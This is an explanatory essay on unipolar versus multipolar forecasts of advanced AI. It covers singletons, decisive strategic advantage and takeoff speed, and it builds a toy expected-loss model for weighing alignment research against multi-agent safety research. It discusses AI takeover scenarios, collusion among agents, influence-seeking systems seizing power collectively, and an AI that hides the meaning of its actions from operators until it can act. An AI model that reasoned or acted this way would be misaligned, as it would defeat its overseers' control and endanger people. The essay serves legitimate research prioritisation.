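# Unipolar versus multipolar AI forecasts and the choice between alignment and multi-agent safety research

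## What do unipolar and multipolar mean, and why might research priorities depend on them?

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence differ over how many actors will hold power once AI systems outperform people at most tasks. In a unipolar outcome, one actor, which may be a developer, a state, a coalition or an AI system, can override all the others. In a multipolar outcome, two or more actors keep enough power that none can override the rest. Polarity refers to which of these outcomes occurs. The terms come from international relations. According to the EA Forum wiki (2021), scholars in that field call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar when it has one, two, or more than two centres of power. Writers on AI often use "multipolar" for any world with more than one centre of power.

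The forecast matters most to people choosing which research to do or fund. Two funders might agree that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, but disagree about how many powerful systems there will be. One expects a single company to pull far ahead of its rivals within months. She funds work on alignment, roughly the problem of getting an AI system to act on someone else's values, because she thinks the future will depend on what that one system does. The other expects a dozen companies and several governments to run comparable systems for decades. He funds work on how AI systems bargain, collude and fight, because he thinks war could break out even if every system does what its owner wants. Both accept that the other's problem is real, but polarity is a crux for them, meaning a belief that would change their conclusion if it changed.

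*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay contrasting the two pictures, gives reasoning that could support either funder. If one AI system takes control of everything, alignment has to work the first time, because nobody will be able to try again. A more careful developer who finishes second achieves nothing, so time spent on safety trades off sharply against the chance of winning. If many systems of roughly equal power persist, a badly aligned early system is a setback developers can learn from, and a developer who arrives a few months late loses market share. The other systems might even keep a rogue one in check, provided that attack is not much easier than defence and that enough of them are aligned.

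The essay also gives reasons to think a multipolar world would be worse. Nobody can make sure that every system in it is aligned, and competition may favour systems that devote no resources to human welfare over those that devote some, so a world that starts well could get worse. All these arguments are based on the structure of the two situations, and the essay calls itself highly speculative. Using them to set a research budget requires an estimate of expected loss, which is the probability of each bad outcome times its severity, summed over outcomes.

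### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

A world with one power at the top is usually called a "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

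A singleton could be a human institution, such as a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent system that no other entity could thwart. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that spreads because its followers favor one another, until rejecting it is no longer advantageous. By the same reasoning, a treaty system could be a singleton if it could hold every signatory to its terms and had enough control over the world's affairs. A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent one might go almost unnoticed while it enforced a few background conditions.

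According to Bostrom, these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems. A singleton could end arms races, or stop a scramble to burn up the resources of space. The drawback is that everyone's future then depends on it. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set it a better example, but none of these remedies is available under a bad singleton. So a unipolar outcome can remove some of the dangers that worry the second funder, but it makes an error in the values of whoever or whatever rules much harder to undo.

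Bostrom's related idea of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) concerns what an actor could do rather than how the world is organised. An actor has a DSA if its technological and other advantages are sufficient for complete world domination, whether or not it uses them. Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discussed whether the United States had a DSA just after the Second World War (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014). One member thought the country could have dominated the world if it had dropped its few atomic bombs on Soviet cities and quickly built more. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace found it plausible that the United States as a whole had a DSA, but pointed out that any small group involved in the bomb would have found it hard to dominate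 the world.

Whether a front-runner in AI gets that far depends heavily on its lead and on takeoff speed. The lead is its distance from the next actor, measured in time, capability or undisclosed ideas. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Neither means much alone, since a six-month lead is enormous if takeoff lasts a week and slight if it lasts ten years. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, a self-improving system must double its capability in much less time than its lead over the closest competitor.

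### The single-winner and many-actor pictures

Early writing on the dangers of AI mostly assumed a fast takeoff that would produce a single winner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, pictured an AI that improved itself with a doubling time of seconds to hours. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, he assumed that it could think at about the clock speed of a processor. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise allowed that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length, described a different world in *The Age of Em* (2016), where software copies of human minds do most of the work and compete in an economy. Grace (2015), in *Event*, had announced a workshop with Hanson on research projects for futures in which society continues to contain many similarly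 influential agents. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed with Bostrom in a comment to the 2014 reading group that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), especially if they surprised most of the world. Short of that, he wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional." His position depends heavily on takeoff speed, and opinion on that has shifted somewhat. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* still describes the single winner as the assumption behind most discussion "at least up until recently", but leans weakly away from Yudkowsky's version of it, partly because training a successor to a present-day model takes months.

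### Which actors, and at what time

People who appear to disagree about polarity are sometimes counting different things: developers, states or AI systems. Suppose one company beats all its competitors and then runs its affairs through thousands of AI agents. Anyone who counts developers will call the result unipolar. Anyone who counts AI systems may call it multipolar, and has reason to if the agents can make deals with one another without the company's knowledge. Or suppose two rival states sign a treaty on AI and set up a body to enforce it. The states still have different governments and aims, and the world remains multipolar if either could defy the treaty without consequence. If neither could, the enforcing body looks much like a singleton, even though neither state has conquered the other.

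The choice of unit also changes how people classify disasters. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* takes nations as its actors and lists three main types of stable outcome: unipolar, multipolar and existential catastrophe. A misaligned AI system that seized control of the world would fit most naturally under catastrophe. Someone who counts AI systems would call the same event clearly unipolar. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same future but report different probabilities of unipolarity.

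Definitions of the multipolar case also differ. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* entry requires only that no single AI or agent take over the world, so a stand-off between two superpowers would qualify. That stand-off would not fit what Grace's workshop had in mind, which was a large number of agents with similar influence. The difference affects which research methods are suitable. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* distinguishes an oligopoly of a few AI systems, whose moves researchers can model directly with game theory, from a world of almost countless systems, which calls for the tools of economics and evolutionary biology.

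Whether a forecast is unipolar or multipolar also depends on whether it describes the transition, while AI is overtaking people and power is changing hands, or the settled outcome afterwards. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is about the settled outcome, and holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thinks it more likely true than not, partly because of the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. Someone can accept the hypothesis and still expect several AI powers to face each other for decades first.

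The scenario *AI 2027* shows that a world can be multipolar during the transition to advanced AI and unipolar at the end. As *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* recounts it, the leading American company's AI either takes over the world or forms a coalition with its nearest Chinese counterpart, and they split the world between them. The coalition version involves two developers, two states and two AI systems during the transition, but the essay classifies the result as a single-winner outcome. Research on bargaining between AI systems would be directly relevant to this version, because the terms of the merger would determine what the resulting system was like. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* predicts a short transition, arguing that a period in which the relative power of nations shifts dramatically cannot last long. There may still be enough time for a war during a short transition.

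### Principals, delegation and two kinds of failure

Polarity describes who has power. AI safety research more often starts from the relation between an AI system and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat this relation as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They define alignment as getting an AI system to behave well by the standards of someone else's values, whether those of one person, an institution or all of humanity. They sort delegation into four settings, according to whether there is one human stakeholder or several and one AI system or several. The name of each setting lists the humans first.

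| Setting | Human stakeholders | AI systems | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One | One | A person with one AI assistant |
| Single/multi | One | Several | A company that runs thousands of agents |
| Multi/single | Several | One | Governments that share control of one system |
| Multi/multi | Several | Several | Competing traders, each with its own algorithms |

An institution can count as one stakeholder if it is organised and united enough to be modelled as a single human from the AI system's perspective. Critch and Krueger say it is an open research question when institutions meet this condition. A company whose board, staff and regulators want different things may formally be one stakeholder but in practice be several. The number of AI systems can be just as unclear, since it is sometimes useful to view the same set of programs both as many systems and as one composite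 system.

The settings also change over time. Once a single party can get a powerful system to do as it asks, outsiders will want a share of the control, and the system's creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators also have a commercial reason to sell copies, and other research groups have strong reasons to reproduce what they see. Critch and Krueger call this expectation the multiplicity thesis, and it is largely why they want technical work on multi/multi problems to begin early. But the thesis is about incentives, which others may be able to block. Bostrom argues that an agency with a decisive lead could use its superiority to stop others from catching up.

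The two settings help to separate two kinds of failure. In single-system misalignment, an AI system pursues goals that its own principal does not want. A multi-agent failure is harm that comes from the interaction of several AI systems or their principals, and it can happen even if each system serves its principal. Critch and Krueger offer the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a small historical analogy, since it followed from competing parties' use of trading algorithms. Critch took the idea further in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, where he argues that some processes, such as wars and economies, are robust in that it hardly matters which agent carries out which part. If such a process is harmful, replacing one participant with a better-behaved one changes little, because another will take over the same role.

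Misalignment is only loosely tied to unipolar outcomes, and multi-agent failure to multipolar ones, because both problems can arise in either case. The company with thousands of agents has no rival left but may still have to worry about collusion among its own systems. Governments that jointly put one AI system in charge of enforcing a treaty have created something close to a singleton, but before they can align it they must bargain over whose values it should follow. In a multipolar world, each power still needs aligned systems, since a government cannot keep an agreement if the AI systems that carry out its policy do something else.

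## How does a forecast of polarity enter an expected-loss calculation?

A forecast of polarity determines how much weight an expected-loss calculation gives to the dangers of a unipolar world and how much it gives to those of a multipolar world. The model below illustrates this with four made-up probabilities.

Let p be the probability of a multipolar outcome, so that 1 − p is the probability of a unipolar one. Let aU be the probability that misalignment causes a catastrophe if the outcome is unipolar, and aM the same probability if it is multipolar. Finally, let c be the probability that multi-agent failure causes a catastrophe in a multipolar world that has escaped misalignment. If every catastrophe is equally bad, with a severity of 1, the expected losses are simply probabilities:

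Misalignment loss = (1 − p)aU + p·aM

Multi-agent loss = p(1 − aM)c

The factor (1 − aM) prevents double counting, since a war cannot destroy a world that a misaligned system has already destroyed. Misalignment can happen in both kinds of world, so it has a term for each, and a rise in p only shifts the misalignment loss from aU towards aM. The multi-agent loss appears only in the multipolar term, so it is proportional to p.

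The break-even probability, p*, is the value of p at which the two losses are equal:

(1 − p)aU + p·aM = p(1 − aM)c

aU = p[aU − aM + (1 − aM)c]

p* = aU / (aU − aM + (1 − aM)c)

Multi-agent failure accounts for more of the loss than misalignment when p is above p*, but p* is below 1 only if (1 − aM)c is greater than aM. If a multipolar outcome is certain, the misalignment loss is aM and the multi-agent loss is (1 − aM)c. If the misalignment loss is larger in that case, lowering p cannot reverse the order, because unipolar worlds add only to the misalignment loss. If aM is 0.5 or more, the forecast cannot change the ranking, because c cannot exceed 1. If aM is 0.2, the forecast can change the ranking only if c is above 0.25.

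The values aU = 0.3, aM = 0.1 and c = 0.2 would suit someone who thinks developers in a multipolar world can recover from early mistakes, but who also takes war and ruinous competition seriously. Here (1 − aM)c is 0.18, which is more than 0.1, so there is a break-even at 0.3 / 0.38, or about 0.79. The table gives the losses for several forecasts, and repeats the multi-agent column with c raised to 0.5.

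| p | Misalignment loss | Multi-agent loss, c = 0.2 | Multi-agent loss, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

If c is 0.2, someone who thinks a multipolar outcome is twice as likely as a unipolar one (p = 0.67) should still expect misalignment to do more damage than multi-agent failures. If c is 0.5, the same forecast gives an expected loss of 0.30 from multi-agent failures and 0.17 from misalignment, and the break-even forecast p* falls to about 0.46. Two funders with the same polarity forecast can therefore rank the problems differently because they disagree about how dangerous a world of well-aligned rivals would be.

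### From total loss to the next unit of work

A funder who can pay one more salary needs to know how much it would reduce each loss, and it may not reduce the larger loss more. Suppose one more unit of alignment research removes some share of the misalignment loss, and one more unit of multi-agent research removes some share of the multi-agent loss. With c = 0.2 and p = 0.5, these losses are 0.20 and 0.09, so the share removed by multi-agent research has to be about 2.2 times the share removed by alignment research for the two units to be worth the same. At p = 0.67, it has to be about 1.4 times as large.

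These ratios are slightly too favorable to alignment research. Some of the multipolar worlds it saves from misalignment will still suffer a multi-agent catastrophe, so its benefit in multipolar worlds must be multiplied by (1 − c). This correction lowers the required ratios to about 2.1 and 1.3.

The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework is a way of estimating the shares. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. The quantitative version defines the three factors so that their units cancel:

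- Importance is the good done per percentage of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra person or dollar.

The product of importance, tractability and neglectedness is the good done per extra person or dollar. In the model, importance is the expected loss, and it is the only factor in which p appears directly. Tractability times neglectedness is the share of that loss that one more person removes.

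Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and 100 on multi-agent safety (these figures are also invented). One more person enlarges the alignment field by 0.1% and the multi-agent field by 1%, a tenfold difference in neglectedness. Suppose also that multi-agent problems are harder to make progress on, so doubling the effort would remove 4% of the multi-agent loss, compared with 10% of the misalignment loss for alignment. The share of the multi-agent loss that an extra multi-agent researcher removes is then four times the share of the misalignment loss that an extra alignment researcher removes (10 × 0.4 = 4). This exceeds the 2.2 required at p = 0.5, so the next person would reduce expected loss more by working on multi-agent safety, even though it is the smaller problem.

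If r is the ratio of the two shares, the break-even forecast for the next unit of work is:

p* = aU / (aU − aM + r(1 − aM)c)

With r = 4, the break-even probability of a multipolar outcome falls from 0.79 to about 0.33, so a funder who thought a unipolar outcome twice as likely as a multipolar one would be nearly indifferent between the two fields. If both fields had the same number of people, r would be 0.4, and no forecast of polarity could favour the multi-agent researcher.

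A small field's advantage shrinks as the field grows. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort solves about the same amount. If so, and if alignment stays at 1,000 people, the multi-agent field in the example should grow to roughly 180 people at p = 0.5, or roughly 290 at p = 0.67, before the next recruit would do more good in alignment. So the forecast can affect how large a field should be even when it does not change which field should get the next person.

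80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two extra points mean ten times the effect. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.67 changes the ratio of the losses by a factor of about 1.6, or roughly 0.4 points. 80,000 Hours calls its conversions of these scores into actual impact extremely approximate and considers tractability typically the hardest factor to judge. A one-point error in either field's tractability score would have a larger effect than this change in the forecast.

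The result also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, as malaria does beside global health. Comparing a promising part of multi-agent research with all of alignment would unfairly favor the multi-agent work in the same way. The calculation must also handle work that contributes to a problem without aiming at it. For example, AI companies want products that follow instructions, and economists study bargaining for their own reasons. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of its neglectedness score and lowers the tractability score instead, because others will already have tried many of the promising ideas.

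Neglectedness can also change before research produces results. In *Some AI research areas*, Critch scored how neglected research fields were in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment, scored 5 out of 10 for 2015, 4 for 2020 and 0 for 2030. Preference learning, which aims to infer what people want, scored 5, 1 and 0. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. But if a funder agreed with them, the small number of people working on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 would be a weaker reason to fund it.

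The framework is most useful when returns diminish, but a new field may need several people before any of them can achieve much. According to the *ITN framework* entry, Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have replaced neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work affects the value of additional work. Leverage can also handle constant or rising returns. *Evaluation Frameworks* says that the three factors are only a guide to an investment's true marginal impact. A funder who can directly estimate what a project would achieve has little need for them.

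### What the model leaves out

Catastrophes differ in how bad they are. If the average multi-agent catastrophe is k times as bad as the average misalignment catastrophe, k multiplies (1 − aM)c in the break-even formula, just as r does. Suppose that nine in ten multi-agent catastrophes are as bad as extinction and the tenth is ten times worse, perhaps because one power carries out a threat to create suffering on a vast scale. The average severity is then 1.9, and p* falls from 0.79 to about 0.55. If competition instead typically wastes half of what the future could have been worth, k is 0.5 and the multi-agent loss is smaller at every value of p. Misaligned systems could also produce outcomes worse than extinction, so a funder has to compare the average severity of both kinds of failure instead of adding a penalty to only one.

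Some failures result from both misalignment and competition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that must choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. When they are nearly level, both may race even though they accept that a mutual race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more. If the race then produces a misaligned system that destroys them both, the loss falls under aM, although either better alignment techniques or an agreement not to race might have prevented it.

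The multi-agent loss therefore understates how much loss multi-agent research could prevent. If racing causes half of the misalignment catastrophes in multipolar worlds, then at p = 0.5 such research could prevent up to 0.115 of expected loss instead of 0.09. Alignment research still addresses 0.20. These figures sum to more than the total loss of 0.29 because the two kinds of research could prevent some of the same catastrophes. The required ratio falls from 2.2 to about 1.7.

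Progress on one problem can also make the other worse. *Summary of AI Research Considerations*, a summary of Critch and Krueger's report, suggests that solving some single/single problems could speed up the deployment of powerful AI systems. In the model, such alignment research would lower aM but raise c. At p = 0.5, eliminating misalignment from multipolar worlds would cut the total loss from 0.29 to 0.25, but a rise in c from 0.2 to 0.28 would cancel that gain.

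The calculation takes p, the probability of a multipolar outcome, as given, but governments and companies can influence it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a national project through which the United States might seek a decisive strategic advantage, as well as a halt to dangerous AI development. To value such actions, a funder needs to know the rate at which the total loss changes with p, which is aM + (1 − aM)c − aU. With c = 0.2, this rate is −0.02, so making a multipolar outcome ten percentage points less likely would raise the total loss by only 0.002. With c = 0.5, the rate is 0.25, and the same change would cut the loss by 0.025, as much as removing an eighth of the misalignment loss at p = 0.5.

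That sum assumes that p can change while everything else stays the same. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that China might threaten war if it knew the United States was building superintelligence to gain such an advantage. An attempt to make the world unipolar could therefore fail to change p and still raise c.

The model also omits multi-agent failures in a unipolar world, such as collusion among one company's agents. If these failures caused a catastrophe in 5% of the unipolar worlds that avoided misalignment, they would add about 0.02 to the multi-agent loss at p = 0.5.

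### A larger map of the same disagreement

The four probabilities also depend on one another. A much larger diagram in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) shows some of the connections. It is an attempt to map the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic AI risk, and it extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Each node stands for a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity. An arrow between two nodes means information about one changes the probability of the other, whether or not one causes the other.

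The map addresses two questions rather than giving p a single node. The first is whether high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do) will be distributed among many comparably powerful systems. The second is whether any project or coalition will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The answers depend partly on takeoff. The team explains in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* that a sudden jump in capability would probably leave one project in front, while faster growth makes it harder for laggards to catch up by imitation. But speed does not settle the question, because every project might accelerate equally. The team reads both Yudkowsky and Christiano as expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement almost without limit, but reads only Yudkowsky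 as expecting the resulting capability to be concentrated.

Takeoff speed also affects misalignment. In *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, the team assumes that faster progress makes misalignment more likely, because people have less time to notice bad behaviour and correct it. A fast takeoff would then lower p and raise both aU and aM. Suppose that fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, with these made-up values and c at 0.2 in both:

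| Takeoff | p | aU | aM | Misalignment loss | Multi-agent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The average inputs are the same as in the first example at p = 0.5, and the average losses are almost the same. But the ranking reverses in the slow case, where p is 0.7, well below the earlier break-even of 0.79. So evidence about takeoff speed could change a funder's mind more than the shift in p alone would suggest, because it is also evidence about how hard alignment will be.

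The map ends in several kinds of disaster, which fit the terms of the small model fairly well.

| Failure in the MTAIR map | Does anyone gain a DSA? | Does it need misaligned AI? | Closest term in the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned project takes over | Yes | Usually | (1 − p)aU |
| Slow-rolling catastrophe: many systems pursue poor proxies for what people want | No | Yes | p·aM |
| Correlated automation failure: many influence-seeking systems together take power from people | No | Yes | p·aM |
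| Extreme Moloch: competition between people or groups destroys most of what they value | No | No | p(1 − aM)c |

Two of the map's three failures without a DSA need misaligned systems, so alignment is still a large problem if the future is multipolar. The division between misalignment and multi-agent failure is rough. In correlated automation failure, for example, misaligned systems have to take power collectively, so research on collusion might help to stop them. The "usually" in the first row covers a project whose AI does exactly what its leaders ask, but whose leaders want something terrible. The small model has no term for that case, which is neither misalignment with the system's principal nor multi-agent failure.

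Some earlier work did not account for failure without a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), for example, has no place for c because it follows a single chain: an AI improves itself, one or more superintelligent systems result, they gain a DSA over humanity, and they use it to cause a catastrophe.

The MTAIR team lists several weaknesses in its account of these disasters. The logic is more binary than the team thinks is justified. The account also leaves out the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control, and the possibility that some systems are aligned and others are not. The second omission could matter a great deal to anyone who hopes that aligned systems will restrain the rest.

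The project planned to ask experts for probabilities, but its follow-up, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, quantifies only one argument about misalignment, from a report by Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to reach a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Reviewers of his report gave widely different figures. Building such models is slow, so Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents a system that extracts formal probabilistic models from written arguments.

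The follow-up also shows how to handle a very uncertain input. When the team replaced Carlsmith's six numbers with increasingly wide distributions, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely changed. Expected loss depends on the mean. A funder might think there is a 70% chance that c is 0.05 and a 30% chance that it is 0.55. Her median for c is 0.05, which would make the multi-agent loss at p = 0.5 about a ninth of the misalignment loss. But her mean is 0.2, which makes the multi-agent loss 0.09, as in the first example, or nearly half the misalignment loss.

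## How far ahead can one AI developer get?

A lead is worth more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, partly because a slow takeoff gives rivals time to copy, steal or rediscover what the leader knows.

### Takeoff speed and the gap between projects

Bostrom's argument for a single winner starts from the gap between the leading project and the runner-up. According to Grace's summary of his chapter on the subject, the leaders in some historical technology races were a few months to a few years ahead. If an AI system can go from human level to superintelligence in days, a project with a lead of a few months will complete its takeoff before the next project's begins. The argument also works if the two takeoffs overlap. If capability doubles every week during takeoff and the second project starts four weeks late, it will have a sixteenth of the first project's capability when the first reaches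 superintelligence.

*Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's notes on the previous chapter, covers Bostrom's reasons for expecting a quick takeoff. In his account, the speed of improvement depends on optimisation power (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system) and recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). At first people supply nearly all the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, much of it comes from the AI system itself, and each improvement makes the system better at finding the next. He also expects recalcitrance to fall, so he thinks a fast or medium takeoff is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book and disagrees with it.

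The argument also doesn't show how far ahead the first project will be when it reaches the crossover. Until then, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which Grace points out is probably improving about as fast. Several other projects may therefore be close behind.

Christiano argued in a reply for the same reading group that new technologies usually spread. He said that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage makes up for its size. He argued that the group will normally sell or lease the technology, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

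This reply depends on progress being fairly continuous, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated in a published chat. Christiano expects that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one that brings almost as much economic growth and military power. If he is right, a runner-up whose system is slightly worse than the leader's would be almost as powerful.

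Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a slightly worse system but denies that its effects must be nearly as large. An hour before the first nuclear pile became critical, for example, it was almost critical but could not yet sustain a chain reaction. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added few new ideas to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. Some abilities matter only once they are complete. An AI system that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

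Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what the gap between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. Christiano argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do optimise AI systems for it, so the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a small change in design can add many abilities at once.

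A lead of a given length is worth much more if Yudkowsky is right that usefulness jumps at a threshold. A company that is seven weeks ahead may then spend that time with an ability that nobody else has, whereas if usefulness rises smoothly, it only has a slightly better product. Measurements of past gaps cannot distinguish these cases until some developer reaches such a threshold.

### Can a slow takeoff still produce a large lead?

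Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, tried to show in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could win even if Christiano was right about takeoff. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance that a single project or AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) at 30% or more.

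He began with military history, claiming that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A nation 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have taken over. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years to about four months should be enough.

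He then explained how a project could build such a lead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. In his toy model, each project chooses whether to publish or hoard each of its innovations, and it can use its own hoard as well as everything public. The project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even if the others discover far more in total. It also innovates slightly faster than the runner-up, so the gap between their hoards grows.

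The leader would have to keep its secrets for several years. Kokotajlo thought this was possible because faster research would not make leaks and successful spying 10 or 100 times more common. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology within its borders, but he thought secrets leaked much more easily from a whole economy than from an AI project. He also did not expect the leader to have to sell its secrets for money. DeepMind was losing roughly a billion dollars a year when he wrote, and its parent company covered the losses.

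The other projects might form a coalition to shut the leader out, but Kokotajlo argued that sharing AI research would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because the research depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would in effect be another single project, which could itself gain a DSA.

His illustration includes a doubtful calculation. The leading project starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months partway through takeoff. He compares those six months to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so to meet his own 30-year standard, progress would have to be 60 times faster.

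Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that he had confused a lead in undisclosed ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks and the rival gains 100 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone's research then becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and can make up the difference in less than four months. The leader now needs 3,000 undisclosed ideas to stay three years ahead.

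He pictures two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, the second entering three seconds after the first. The distance between them increases as they speed up, but the second car remains three seconds behind. Similarly, if two projects keep all their discoveries to themselves, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays fixed. Suppose instead that the leading project makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. In the analogy, a strong wind behind both cars supplies 90% of the first car's acceleration. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind.

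The same thing happens in the numerical example. Suppose that after the speed-up the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 of them public and 100 its own, while the rival gains 980. After three years, the leader's lead has grown from 300 ideas to 360, but in time it has fallen from three years to a little over four months. If the leader instead makes 300 of its 1,000 discoveries itself and the rival gains only 800 ideas a year, the leader ends up 900 ideas ahead, or more than 13 months. The leader's share of new research therefore matters a great deal. Kokotajlo thinks a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a DSA.

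A tenfold speed-up shortens the lead that Kokotajlo thinks a project needs from 30 years to 3, but it also shortens the leader's actual lead from 3 years to about 0.3. The leader still has only a tenth of the lead it needs, so the lower requirement does not save the original argument. General acceleration helps a leader only if something else increases its share of the discoveries.

Secrecy might be one such factor. A commenter on the review suggested that if research speeds up but spying does not, a leader can accumulate more ideas before they leak. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would offset the lead time the leader automatically loses. He still thinks a decisive strategic advantage is possible in a slow takeoff, though he says his main argument for it was wrong.

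### How fast self-improvement would have to be

An AI system that improved itself in private would depend much less on public ideas. But to get far ahead, it would still have to double its capability in much less time than the length of its lead. If two projects follow the same exponential curve, with capability doubling every D, and the leader is ahead by a time L, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the other project. The table shows this ratio for leads of seven weeks and seven months.

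| Doubling time | Leader's advantage, seven-week lead | Leader's advantage, seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Three months | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| One month | 3 times | 128 times |
| One week | 128 times | Over a billion times |

Current training methods make the speeds in the fast rows hard to reach. Training a successor to a leading model commonly takes three to six months. If each round of self-improvement needed a new training run, the leader could not finish one round in seven weeks, and only one or two in seven months. Chips, power and data centres also take months or years to obtain, no matter how capable the AI system ordering them is.

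But an AI system could improve in ways that need no retraining. Developers can change the software around a model, such as its tools and memory, as fast as they can write and test code. A future system might also learn new skills while it works, as people do. Such improvements could come much faster than new models, though it is unclear how far they could go before the underlying model limited them.

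The table assumes that every doubling takes the same time. If returns diminish, each doubling takes longer than the last, and a fixed head start matters less over time. Suppose each developer's capability grows with the square of the time since its takeoff began, and the leader starts six months before its rival. One year after the leader starts, it is four times as capable as its rival. After five years it is only about 1.2 times as capable, although the rival is still six months behind.

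If returns increase, the opposite happens. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The leader's capability would then double an unlimited number of times within a year or, more realistically, run into some physical limit. A rival six months behind would have doubled its capability once by then. This is close to what Bostrom has in mind, and the initial lead need not be longer than the gaps he finds in history.

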